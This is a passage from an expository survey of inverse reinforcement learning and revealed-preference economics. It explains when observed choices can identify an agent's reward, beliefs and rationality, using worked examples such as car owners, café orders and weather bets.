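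We can do the test by hand for the two car owners. Replacing a good car improves an owner's prospects half as much as replacing a worn one. So if we subtract twice the log odds of replacing a good car from the log odds of replacing a worn one, the future values cancel and the difference depends only on immediate rewards. Two owners with the same reward must therefore have the same difference. It is 0.12 + 2 × 2.94 = 6.0 for the patient owner and −1.37 + 2 × 3.68 = 6.0 for the impatient one.

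As with Sen's apple, the test depends on how the observer describes the options. It assumes that trying a jammed door is worth as much as going through a working one. If the reward may depend on whether the door opens, the 73% shows only what a failed attempt is worth. When behaviour fails the test, it may be because the agents have different rewards, because their choices differ in how noisy they are, or because one agent didn't notice that the door was jammed.

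### Changes that reveal little

Choices from two budgets that never cross can't show that a shopper is inconsistent, and some changes of environment are just as uninformative about an agent's reward. Rolland and colleagues showed how to check Cao and colleagues' condition by computing directly from the transition matrices. The condition held for all 100 pairs of random environments they tested, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, with moves going astray more often in one than in the other.

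Observing agents in different environments can't settle the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. A farmer may love sunshine for its own sake, but she can't affect it, so her choices would be the same if she hated it. Watching farmers in other climates wouldn't help, because they can't control the weather either. Rolland and colleagues point out that economic models often include variables like this, such as customer demand or stock prices.

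A change may also be too small to be useful. If the door out of A fails one time in twenty instead of jamming, the original and shaped rewards predict rates of trying it that differ by less than two percentage points, and telling them apart would take thousands of observations. With the jammed door the gap is 46 points, which a few dozen observations would reveal. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities add to the problem, because two environments can appear different enough when they aren't. Rolland and colleagues therefore calculate how large a safety margin the condition needs when the probabilities are estimated.

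A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with a fixed number of steps and a reward that stays the same throughout, in environments without randomness. The future matters less as the deadline approaches, and not at all on the last step. On that step, the agent in room A therefore goes 73% of the time under the original reward and 27% under the shaped one, as it does when the door is jammed.

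They represent the environment as a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. For behaviour to determine the reward up to a constant, there must be some number of steps after which the agent could be at any point in the graph. This condition fails for a sailor who must alternate months at sea and ashore. Raising the reward of every month at sea would add the same amount to all her possible careers, so her choices can't show whether she likes the sea. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random environments in which the agent has enough different actions.

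### Choosing what to watch

An experimenter who can change the environment doesn't have to wait for a chance event such as a jammed door. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely and watch how the agent responds. They assume the agent makes no mistakes and use a binary search like the one that located the utility of coffee in the fifth section, with states in place of drinks. The search needs only logarithmically many experiments. If the reward depends only on the state, the result is unique up to scale and an additive constant.

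Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who must pick from a fixed list of environments and can run only a few experiments. Trying every environment on the list would give her all the available information, but she can't, so she has to find the few that rule out the most rewards.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) considers a machine that performs a series of tasks for a person and gets a demonstration only when it surprises her by doing worse than she would have done. The aim is to limit the number of surprises, so the machine needs to learn only the parts of her reward that affect the tasks it is given.

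Choosing what to watch matters even more when the agent is responding to the observer. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a reserve on half of all nights and the south on the other half. One poacher ignores patrols. Another gains 2 at an unguarded site and loses 2 at a guarded one, so each site is worth zero to him on average. Both poachers go north half the time, so the rangers can't tell them apart. If the rangers then patrol only the north, the first poacher still goes north half the time, but the second goes south 98% of the time (with σ = 1).

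Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games of this kind, no amount of data from one fixed patrol can guarantee a nearly optimal new one. They propose varying the patrols to learn how the poacher would respond, which is all the rangers need to know, without trying to recover his exact reward. With their method, quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the loss the rangers risk by planning with an estimated reward.

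### Filling the gap with assumptions

Most researchers have data from only one environment and make up the difference with assumptions. In econometrics the usual one is that the reward of one action in each state is known. There is one free number per state and the assumption supplies one fact per state, so the reward becomes unique. If a* is the action with the known reward, the values must satisfy

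V(s) = r(s, a*) − σ ln π(a* | s) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′).

This is one linear equation for each state. Solving these equations gives V, and the formula from the last section then gives all the other rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is also enough.

Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". For the car owner, keeping the car means doing nothing, so an observer might set its reward to 0 in both states, although the true rewards are 3 and 1. To fit her behaviour, the observer must then assign a reward of −2.36 to replacing a good car and 1.27 to replacing a worn one. The observer would wrongly infer that she doesn't care what condition her car is in but enjoys replacing worn cars.

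The observer's rewards reproduce her behaviour perfectly, so he cannot detect the error from the data. But if every good car starts to wear out within a year, she will replace worn cars less often, as we saw, while his rewards imply that she will replace them more often, 61% of the time. His prediction is wrong because he treats a year in a good car and a year in a worn one as equally valuable. The true reward for replacing a car is −1 in both states, so if he had set that reward to 0 in both instead, he would only have added 1 to every reward, which would have left his predictions correct.

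Sometimes this kind of assumption is better justified. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialized online fiction. A reader can stop at any chapter, and the researchers assume that stopping is worth zero and that nothing follows it. The value of any point in the story is then −σ ln π(stop), so the less often people stop at a point, the more they must expect from the rest.

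Suppose that readers stop before chapter 5 10% of the time and before chapter 6 only 1% of the time. With σ = 1 and β = 0.9, these points are worth 2.30 and 4.61, and the reward for reading chapter 5 is

ln 0.9 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 4.61 ≈ −1.95.

Chapter 5 is a chore or an expense that readers put up with to reach what comes next. Lee and colleagues used rewards estimated this way to compare pricing schemes and found that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

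Assuming that stopping is worth zero doesn't change predictions about prices if its actual value is the same everywhere, but it does mislead if that value varies. For example, a reader who stops at a cliffhanger may be bothered for days by not knowing what happened. If she reads on to avoid that, the observer will overestimate how much she expects to enjoy the rest.

Many machine learning researchers instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues relied on this assumption in 2018, in the method that let their disabled ant crawl. Such a reward can't absorb the shaping term, which depends on where each action leads, so the method can separate the two. According to Rawat and Rust, the proof also requires that actions have no random effects, and otherwise the separation is only approximate. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had been imprecise about which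 actions the agent must have, and gave an exact condition. In environments without randomness, a chain must connect all the states, with each state and the next both one step away from some common state. The sailor doesn't meet this condition either, because she never gets to choose between sea and shore.

Behaviour often refutes the assumption, as the car owner's does, but a false assumption can also fit behaviour perfectly. For example, a walker with β = 0.5 and σ = 1 goes between a mountain hut and a village. She gets a reward of 1 from the walk down, −1 from the climb back, and nothing from being in either place. From the hut she goes down 62% of the time, and from the village she climbs 38% of the time. A reward that makes a day in the village worth 1 more than a day at the hut fits both figures exactly. If a landslide then diverts the path down so that it leads back to the hut, she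 will still take it 73% of the time because she enjoys the walk, but an observer who thinks she likes the village will predict 50%.

Researchers can also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few known quantities. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Because the firm can't control those fluctuations, observing it in several environments would never determine an unrestricted reward. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, observing the firm in two environments determined the weights exactly.

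Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period of constant reward as far as the behaviour allows, and provably finds the smallest number of changes. The researcher has to know from another source whether the agent's wants really changed so rarely.

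### When the remaining doubt is harmless

Skalse and colleagues suggest a different approach, which is to begin with the question the observer wants to answer. If every reward that fits the data gives the same answer, it doesn't matter which of them is true. Here is how often the car owner would replace a worn car in several situations, according to three rewards that fit her present behaviour equally well:

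| | True reward | Log-policy reward | Keeping set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| New tax on replacing, worth 1 to her | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| She may not replace a good car | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Good cars always wear out in a year | 37% | 53% | 61% |
| She becomes impatient (β = 0.3) | 20% | 53% | 70% |

The observer can predict the effect of the tax without knowing her reward. The tax subtracts the same known amount from each of the three candidate rewards, so they still differ only by potential shaping. It also leaves the transition probabilities and discount factor unchanged, so the shaping still doesn't affect her choices. But he needs to know how much the tax matters to her compared with σ, which he might learn from how she responded to earlier price changes. The same reasoning covers the ban on replacing good cars, and van der Laan and colleagues add that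 it also holds if the agent becomes more or less noisy.

The last two rows are different because they change what shaping does. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) also found a mix in economic models: predictions about behaviour and welfare can depend heavily on the assumptions used to pick a reward, but important classes of predictions don't depend on them at all. An economist who only wants to predict the effects of a tax can therefore use a convenient but false normalization, as long as nobody later uses the same reward to predict what happens when cars become less reliable.

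Finding the best policy for the same environment also requires little information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all the kinds of data they study are enough, including softmax behaviour and softmax comparisons of trajectories. The exception is comparisons by raters who never make mistakes, which reveal mainly the order of the trajectories. In an environment with randomness, the best policy may also depend on how much better one trajectory is than another.

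### Taking a reward somewhere new

The answer is much less favourable when the environment changes and the reward may depend on the next state. As the unreliable door in the last section showed, an action's average reward could then be anything if its transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers all such actions at once. For any average rewards we assign to them, some reward function produces those averages in the new environment and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. If the change affects every action in a state, the old data place no limit on what the agent might do there.

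The theorem relies on being able to move reward from one outcome of an action to another. If the reward depends only on the state and action, this is impossible, and potential shaping is the only freedom left. Let p be the old transition probabilities and q the new ones. In the new environment, a reward shaped for the old one leads to the same behaviour as the true reward plus

β Σ [ p(s′ | s, a) − q(s′ | s, a) ] h(s′).

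This error is zero for any action whose transition probabilities stay the same, and a small change produces a large error only if h is large. For example, if the door fails one time in ten instead of jamming, h(B) must be below −20 to reverse the prediction, rather than below −2. An observer who can rule out such extreme values can therefore trust predictions about small changes.

The appropriate kind of reward depends on the case. A car buyer pays the same price however long the car lasts, so a reward for the action makes sense. Someone who buys a lottery ticket cares mostly about whether it wins, so a reward for the outcome makes more sense.

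Rolland and colleagues work out when data from several environments are enough to find the best softmax policy for a new one, assuming rewards that depend only on state and action. Suppose an observer has watched agents in two environments. Every reward that fits their behaviour gives the right policy for a third environment if and only if watching an agent there would not narrow the set of possible rewards. The observer can compute whether this holds from the transition probabilities and discount factors before anyone acts in the third environment.

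One test of this idea used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The agent cannot influence how the wind changes, so no number of environments reveals the full reward. But after four environments with different wind patterns, a fifth added no information, and a reward that fitted those four led to the right policy in new winds. The investing firm example gave a similar result without assuming any form for the reward. Observing the firm in two environments where productivity fluctuated mildly was enough to predict its behaviour in a third where the fluctuations were at least fifteen times as large. The rewards that remained possible differed only in ways the firm could not affect.

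All of these guarantees are for rewards that fit the behaviour exactly. A reward learned from limited data is only approximately right, and a small average error on those data does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose an agent takes some action once in 10,000 steps, and the learned reward is too high by 10 for that action but correct for everything else. The mean squared error is only 0.01. If the action is really worth 5 less than the agent's usual choice, the learned reward makes it look 5 better. A robot trained on this reward would take the action at every opportunity and lose 5 each time. The average error was small only because the original agent rarely took that action, so the reward needs checking again on the robot's own behaviour.

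## What can be inferred when the agent's rationality is unknown?

In the last two sections, the observer assumed that the agent optimizes perfectly or makes softmax choices. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, and nobody has a full account of how these failures happen. If a woman loses to her grandson at chess every Sunday, she may want to win but play poorly, or she may be a good player who is losing on purpose.

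Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can learn if he assumes nothing about how rational she is. They call the rule that turns a reward R into a policy π the planner, p, so that

π = p(R).

The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. It is the same thing as the behavioural model, except that the observer now has to infer it along with the reward.

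An observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is can't infer its reward from its policy alone, because any reward fits any policy under some planner (a map from rewards to policies). For any policy, one such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. A car owner who keeps a good car and replaces a worn one might therefore want anything, even to own the worst car possible, if her planner would have led to the same policy whatever she wanted.

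Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help. In the last section, the observer could work out the reward by also watching her with the door jammed, because he knew that she made softmax choices in both environments. An unknown planner could produce one set of choice frequencies when the door works and an unrelated set when it jams. The theorem also assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so he couldn't learn anything new from more observations.

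This ignorance can be costly for a robot that has to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward under which its regret (the value it loses by not acting optimally) is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. To see why, take a reward R and its negative, and let V be the value of the robot's policy under R. Its regrets under R and −R add up to

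(max V − V) + (V − min V) = max V − min V,

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies. The robot's policy cancels out, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half of this gap. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the bound. It describes the worst case, and a robot with good reasons to think some rewards more likely than others could do better on average.

### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

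A planner that ignores what the agent wants sounds contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. By this measure, three very odd explanations do well:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
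| Indifferent: always produces the observed policy | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |

With the indifferent planner, the agent acts from habit and wants nothing. With the greedy planner, she gets exactly what she wants at every step, by the kind of redescription discussed in the third section. With the anti-greedy planner, she fails as badly as possible to get what she wants at every step.

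Running a planner on its reward gives the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of these three needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum. The observer can also reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward in any explanation that fits. The reversed agent wants the opposite, but is bad at getting it in exactly the way that produces the same behaviour. This change takes very little code, so simplicity doesn't show whether the grandmother wants to win or lose.

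How much of this is proved depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if steps such as reversing the signs never add more than a small number of bits, c. Their results about simplicity follow from that definition in a few lines. They don't prove that c is small in any particular language, although the steps are easy to program in ordinary ones. Even a few bits can matter. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about a thousand times more probable, and the shorter explanation may not be the true one.

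They also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is more complex than the three odd ones. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and likewise for every other bias. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so deciding what counts as a mistake takes information that the policy doesn't contain. This argument is plausible, but the problem would remain without it, because even if the true explanation were as simple as possible, its reversed version would be about equally simple.

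Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Penalizing slow programs still leaves the indifferent planner near the top, because it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three odd explanations, but a mixture of them could still meet the requirement, for example one that treats the agent as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

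Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Assumptions about rationality matter a great deal when a system can influence the people it learns from. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Two explanations can fit everything she does. If the system treats her as rational in all circumstances, it will infer that she wanted the product and the advertisement served her well. If it assumes such advertisements override her judgement, it will infer that the purchase served her badly.

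### A new ranking for every menu

Economists faced a similar problem when explaining inconsistent choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, allow a person to have several rankings of the options and to use any one of them for each menu. They prove that n − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices from menus drawn from a set of n options.

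The construction starts with an option b that she doesn't choose when everything is available. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she chooses something other than b, the ranking that begins with her choice explains it. If she chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that begins with the missing option puts b above everything else on the menu.

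The café customer orders tea when the menu is tea and coffee, but coffee when it also includes cocoa. Two rankings can explain these orders. She doesn't order tea from the full menu, so tea can be in the middle of both. The first ranking is coffee, then tea, then cocoa, and the second is the reverse. Her coffee order fits the first ranking, and her tea order fits the second because cocoa wasn't on the menu. The same two rankings would cover anything she might order from the other two-drink menus.

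Kalai and colleagues suggest judging such an explanation by the smallest number of rankings it needs. This kind of simplicity test does separate some behaviour from the rest. As the number of options, n, grows, almost all patterns of choice need the full n − 1 rankings. But two rankings are enough, however long the menu is, to explain a diner who switches from chicken to steak whenever frog's legs are available, perhaps because they are a sign of a good kitchen.

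But the number of rankings needed can be high even for behaviour that is easy to describe. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a one-sentence rule, yet her choices require three rankings if there are eight slices, and the number grows with the logarithm of the number of slices. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out how easy it is to say when each ranking applies. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies people who combine several utility functions on each menu, and finds that, under an added assumption, five functions per "mistake" are generically enough.

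### Options she didn't notice

People may also make odd choices because they overlook things. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (*Revealed Attention*, 2012) study someone who has one fixed ranking and chooses the best of the options she notices. If she could overlook anything at any time, every ranking would fit every choice, since she might have noticed only what she chose. They therefore assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices. This is true, for example, of someone who looks only at the first page of search results.

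Suppose a café customer makes these choices:

| Menu | Order |
|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, cocoa | tea |
| Tea, coffee | tea |
| Coffee, cocoa | coffee |
| Tea, cocoa | cocoa |

When coffee disappears from the full menu, she switches from tea to cocoa. If she hadn't noticed the coffee, its disappearance wouldn't have changed her order. So she noticed it and ordered tea anyway, which means she prefers tea to coffee.

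Her choices don't show how she ranks cocoa. She might like it best but overlook it whenever coffee is on the menu, or she might like it least and order it only because she overlooks tea when the menu is tea and cocoa.

In this theory, the observer learns about her ranking only from choices that change when an unchosen option is removed from the menu. If all her choices fit a single ranking, the observer learns nothing about her actual ranking without assuming more about her attention, because she may have that ranking, or she may notice only one option on each menu and have any ranking. If she always notices at least two options, for instance, the observer can infer her whole ranking from her choices between pairs.

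Choices can still contradict the theory, though not when there are only three drinks. Suppose a customer orders tea from tea, coffee and cocoa, but cocoa once the coffee runs out. On another day she orders coffee from tea, coffee and juice, but juice once the tea runs out. Under the theory, the first pair of orders reveals that she prefers tea to coffee, and the second reveals the opposite. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that a complete record of choices fits their theory exactly when the preferences revealed in this way contain no cycle.

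### Going by the choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, ask which options a policymaker should consider better for someone. They answer by looking for agreement among her choices, without trying to explain any mistakes. Option x ranks above y if she never chooses y when x is available.

This ranking cannot contain a cycle. If it did, every option in the cycle would rank below another, so she could never choose any of them from a menu of just those options, yet she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without overruling her by ranking something above an option that she chose when both were available.

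The ranking doesn't compare two options when her choices between them conflict. Suppose she would pay at most 10 for a bottle of wine after hearing an irrelevant low number, and at most 20 after hearing a high one. The ranking then puts the bottle above 9 and below 21, but doesn't compare it with 15. As the effect of these numbers shrinks, so does the range of prices that the ranking can't compare with the bottle.

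For the café customer, the ranking puts tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, but leaves tea and cocoa unranked. This goes further than the attention theory, and it could be wrong. If cocoa is her favourite but she overlooks it whenever coffee is on the menu, the ranking has coffee and cocoa in the wrong order.

Masatlioglu and colleagues give a case in which the attention theory corrects such an error. A shopper likes granola best, then muesli, porridge and cornflakes, but looks only in the front aisle of the supermarket, which holds two products. When all four are in stock, the front aisle has cornflakes and porridge, and she buys porridge. When the cornflakes sell out, muesli takes their place and she buys it. When the porridge sells out too, granola moves to the front aisle and she buys it.

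The shop never displays muesli in the front aisle when it has cornflakes, so she never buys muesli when cornflakes are in stock, and she buys cornflakes when those are the only two products. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking therefore puts cornflakes above muesli, although she prefers muesli. The changes in her choices show that she prefers muesli to porridge and porridge to cornflakes, so the attention theory gets the order right.

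Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices that are poor guides to a person's welfare, which could include choices the person made without seeing all the options. But to set those aside, the analyst must know which options the person saw.

Inferring what is best for a person from her choices can mislead even if she makes no mistakes, because the menu itself may affect her well-being. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who eats candy when she can have candy or an apple, but would be happier with only an apple available and nothing to tempt her. She might still never remove the candy, because doing so would mean admitting that she is weak. Her choices would then be the same as those of someone who simply likes candy.

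### Learning how someone goes wrong

An observer can still make reasonable assumptions about mistakes, such as by considering only planners whose biases are ones psychologists have described. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues did this in 2015, using Bayesian inference to estimate people's biases and preferences at the same time. The biases included short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about the near future.

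Choices can reveal a bias toward the present. For example, someone might choose 10 today over 12 tomorrow, but 12 in 31 days over 10 in 30 days. No daily discount factor β explains both choices, because the first requires β to be below 10/12 and the second requires it to be above that. If the person also multiplies the value of everything after today by a factor k of at most 1, the choices require kβ to be below 10/12 and β to be above it, so k must be less than 1.

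This class of planners is still testable, because it can't explain someone who would wait until tomorrow for 12 rather than take 10 today, but wouldn't wait the extra day a month from now. However, inferring k also requires an assumption about the reward, namely that 10 is worth the same to her today as in a month. If she has a bill to pay tonight, she could make the same choices with no bias.

The observer can reduce this problem by studying the agent's mistakes in situations where it is obvious what she wants. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a coin has just come up heads three times, and a woman chooses a bet that pays 85 on heads and 120 on tails over one that pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails. She surely wants more money, so she must think that tails is now more likely than heads.

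After another three heads, she chooses between two bets on fruit. One pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, and the other pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She takes the first. An observer who assumed that she knew the odds could not explain this, because the other bet offers the same chance of each fruit and pays more of it. But an observer who recognises that she mistakenly expects tails can infer that she prefers oranges, because she is choosing what she thinks will be four oranges over five apples.

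Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe the work, one version starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts its many parameters to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another learns the planner from examples in which the researchers know the reward. The observer has to assume in the first case that the agent is close to rational, and in the second that she plans the same way when he doesn't know what she wants. He can't check either assumption from the behaviour he is trying to explain.

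### Evidence besides choices

An observer can resolve some doubts about the planner by seeing how a person makes her decision. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking, brain scans and records of what online shoppers look at. If an eye-tracker shows that the café customer considered the cocoa before ordering tea, the observer can conclude that she prefers tea to cocoa without waiting for one of her choices to change.

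Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent could reveal even the sign of the reward. Alice has an excellent hand at poker, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in instead of folding. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he does. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when that chance is above one-half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in when that chance is below one-half, she wants him to win.

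This works only if the observer knows what the variables in her program mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and the states of a human brain aren't labelled at all. Using evidence from inside the agent therefore replaces assumptions about her rationality with assumptions about how to interpret her internal states.

Changes in people's choices as they gain experience can also provide evidence. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people make mistakes because of their cognitive limits, but stop making them once they have experienced the options. Under that assumption, observed choices can identify a welfare-relevant preference relation.

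The assumption is reasonable for dishes at a restaurant, but experience doesn't correct every mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment by Giordano and colleagues, who asked long-time heroin addicts how much they would pay for a dose of a substitute drug at a fixed time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although both groups were valuing the same future dose. Even after years of addiction, they misjudged how strong their cravings would be.

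### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

Most IRL researchers choose a simple behavioural model and accept that it is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it puts all policies in the same order.

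| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the order of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimization | none | none (the order may be wrong even if the model is correct) |
| Softmax, planning as if she won't err again | any, if she may take every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong σ |
| Softmax, with an entropy bonus | no simple description | a wrong σ |

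Suppose the agent has two actions in each state and takes the better one 70% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes softmax choice without foresight will conclude that the two actions differ in value by 0.85σ in every state. The observer will correctly identify the better action in each state but misjudge how much it matters to the agent.

Systematic biases are more dangerous because they can make the wrong action the most common one. If the grandmother falls into the same chess trap more often than she avoids it, this observer will conclude that she wants to fall into it. The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Skalse and Abate mention work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this error can be catastrophic in some cases. The observer might make it with the supermarket shopper by assuming that she searched both aisles.

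Under the standard models, an observer who gets the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong can't guarantee that the inferred reward has the right best policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slight error in either can also make the inferred reward more than slightly wrong. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards put all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. However small the error, the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

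The two rooms from the seventh section show how this happens. The agent's discount factor is 0.5, but suppose the observer thinks it is 0.51. He then regards any shaping term of the form 0.51h(s′) − h(s) as harmless. But

0.51h(s′) − h(s) = [0.5h(s′) − h(s)] + 0.01h(s′),

and only the part in brackets is harmless for the real agent. If h is 0 in room A and −1,000 in room B, the remainder subtracts 10 from the reward for every step that ends in B. Someone who later used this reward with the correct discount factor would conclude that the agent should never leave A, when it should really move at every step.

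The observer would have done better to keep using 0.51. The shaping is harmless at that discount factor, so moving would still be optimal in the same two rooms under his inferred reward. His mistake causes harm when he treats that reward as a fact about what the agent wants and combines it with a better estimate of her patience.

Small errors in the observed policy can also have large effects. If a softmax chooser orders tea 50.1% of the time, the observer will infer that she slightly prefers tea to coffee, but at 49.9% he will infer the opposite. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards in a way that ignores scale, so these two conclusions are as far apart as possible. They prove that no behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can avoid this problem. In this example the error would do little harm, since she hardly cares which drink she gets.

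All these results describe the worst case over a very wide class of rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the class may soften them. The noisy car owner shows how much it can help. Suppose the observer knows that her reward for replacing a car is −1 in both states, which leaves no room for shaping. Here is what he infers about the other two rewards from the same behaviour:

| Assumed β | Keeping a good car | Keeping a worn car |
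|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | −0.4 |

A small error in β now causes only a small error in the rewards. If the error is large, he concludes that she dislikes every year in a worn car, when she gets some benefit from it. The table also depends on his being right about the −1, which her behaviour can't confirm.

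## Can goals be told apart from beliefs?

A man who takes an umbrella to work on a dry morning may expect rain, or he may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. Most of the results so far avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the agent knows the real probabilities. Without that assumption, an observer can misread a goal even if the agent has none of the biases described in the last section.

### Bets on the weather

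Suppose a woman can make small bets on tomorrow's weather. A bet pays x if it rains and y if it stays dry, and she values it at

P(rain) w(rain) x + P(dry) w(dry) y,

where P is her belief and w is what an extra unit of money is worth to her in that weather. Economists call utility of this kind state-dependent, because it varies with the state of the world that she is uncertain about. Here are two explanations of her bets:

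| | Belief (rain, dry) | Worth of money (rain, dry) | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is as likely as not, but she would need a taxi | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1/2 |
| Rain is likely, and money is worth the same to her in any weather | 2/3, 1/3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1/2 |

Under both explanations a bet is worth x + y/2, so they rank all bets in the same order. Either way, she would give up anything less than 2 in dry weather to gain 1 in the rain. Any other belief that gives both rain and dry weather some chance would also fit her bets, with suitable values for w. Her bets reveal only the products of belief and utility. Potential shaping also leaves the reward uncertain, even when the observer knows what the agent believes.

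The statistician Leonard Savage seemed to solve the problem in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she maximizes expected utility, with exactly one belief and a utility function that doesn't depend on the state. One axiom requires that if she prefers one prize to another in some state, she prefers it in every state she considers possible. Another requires that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on.

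These axioms rule out some state-dependent utility. Someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain, but the reverse in dry weather, violates the first of them. But a woman who values money twice as much in the rain satisfies both, because she prefers more money in any weather and would rather bet on rain whatever the prize. Savage's theorem assigns her a belief of 2/3 in rain, even if she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. (The theorem also needs infinitely many states, which we could supply by adding a spinner to each bet.) The belief is unique only because Savage requires one utility function for all states, and her choices can't show whether hers is the same in every state.

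The requirement is often implausible. Money may be worth much less to someone too ill to enjoy it, which matters in studying health insurance. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) dropped the requirement and derived beliefs and utilities together by also using preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. We could ask the woman how she would bet if she knew that the chance of rain was 1/2. If she would still swap 2 in dry weather for 1 in the rain, money must be worth twice as much to her in the rain, so her actual belief is (1/2, 1/2). If she would swap only 1 for 1, money is worth the same to her in any weather, so her actual belief is (2/3, 1/3).

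One difficulty is that nobody can watch her choose under a belief she doesn't hold. Her answers might also imply a different belief if we asked about a different hypothetical probability. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the 1983 method chooses this probability arbitrarily, and so doesn't guarantee a unique belief. An earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one, but that belief may differ from the one a standard theorem gives, even for someone whose preferences look state-independent, as this woman's do.

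### Supplying the beliefs

Laboratory experimenters can tell people the probabilities, as Choi and colleagues did when they said that each account was equally likely to pay. Experimenters can also use events that hardly affect how much people value money, such as the coin tosses in the last section.

Outside the laboratory, econometricians usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but it leaves fewer unknowns to infer from behaviour. The car owner's policy supplies only two numbers, while her rewards, her beliefs about how cars wear out and her discount factor make nine unknowns. Under rational expectations, the observer can estimate four of these, the transition probabilities, from records of real cars.

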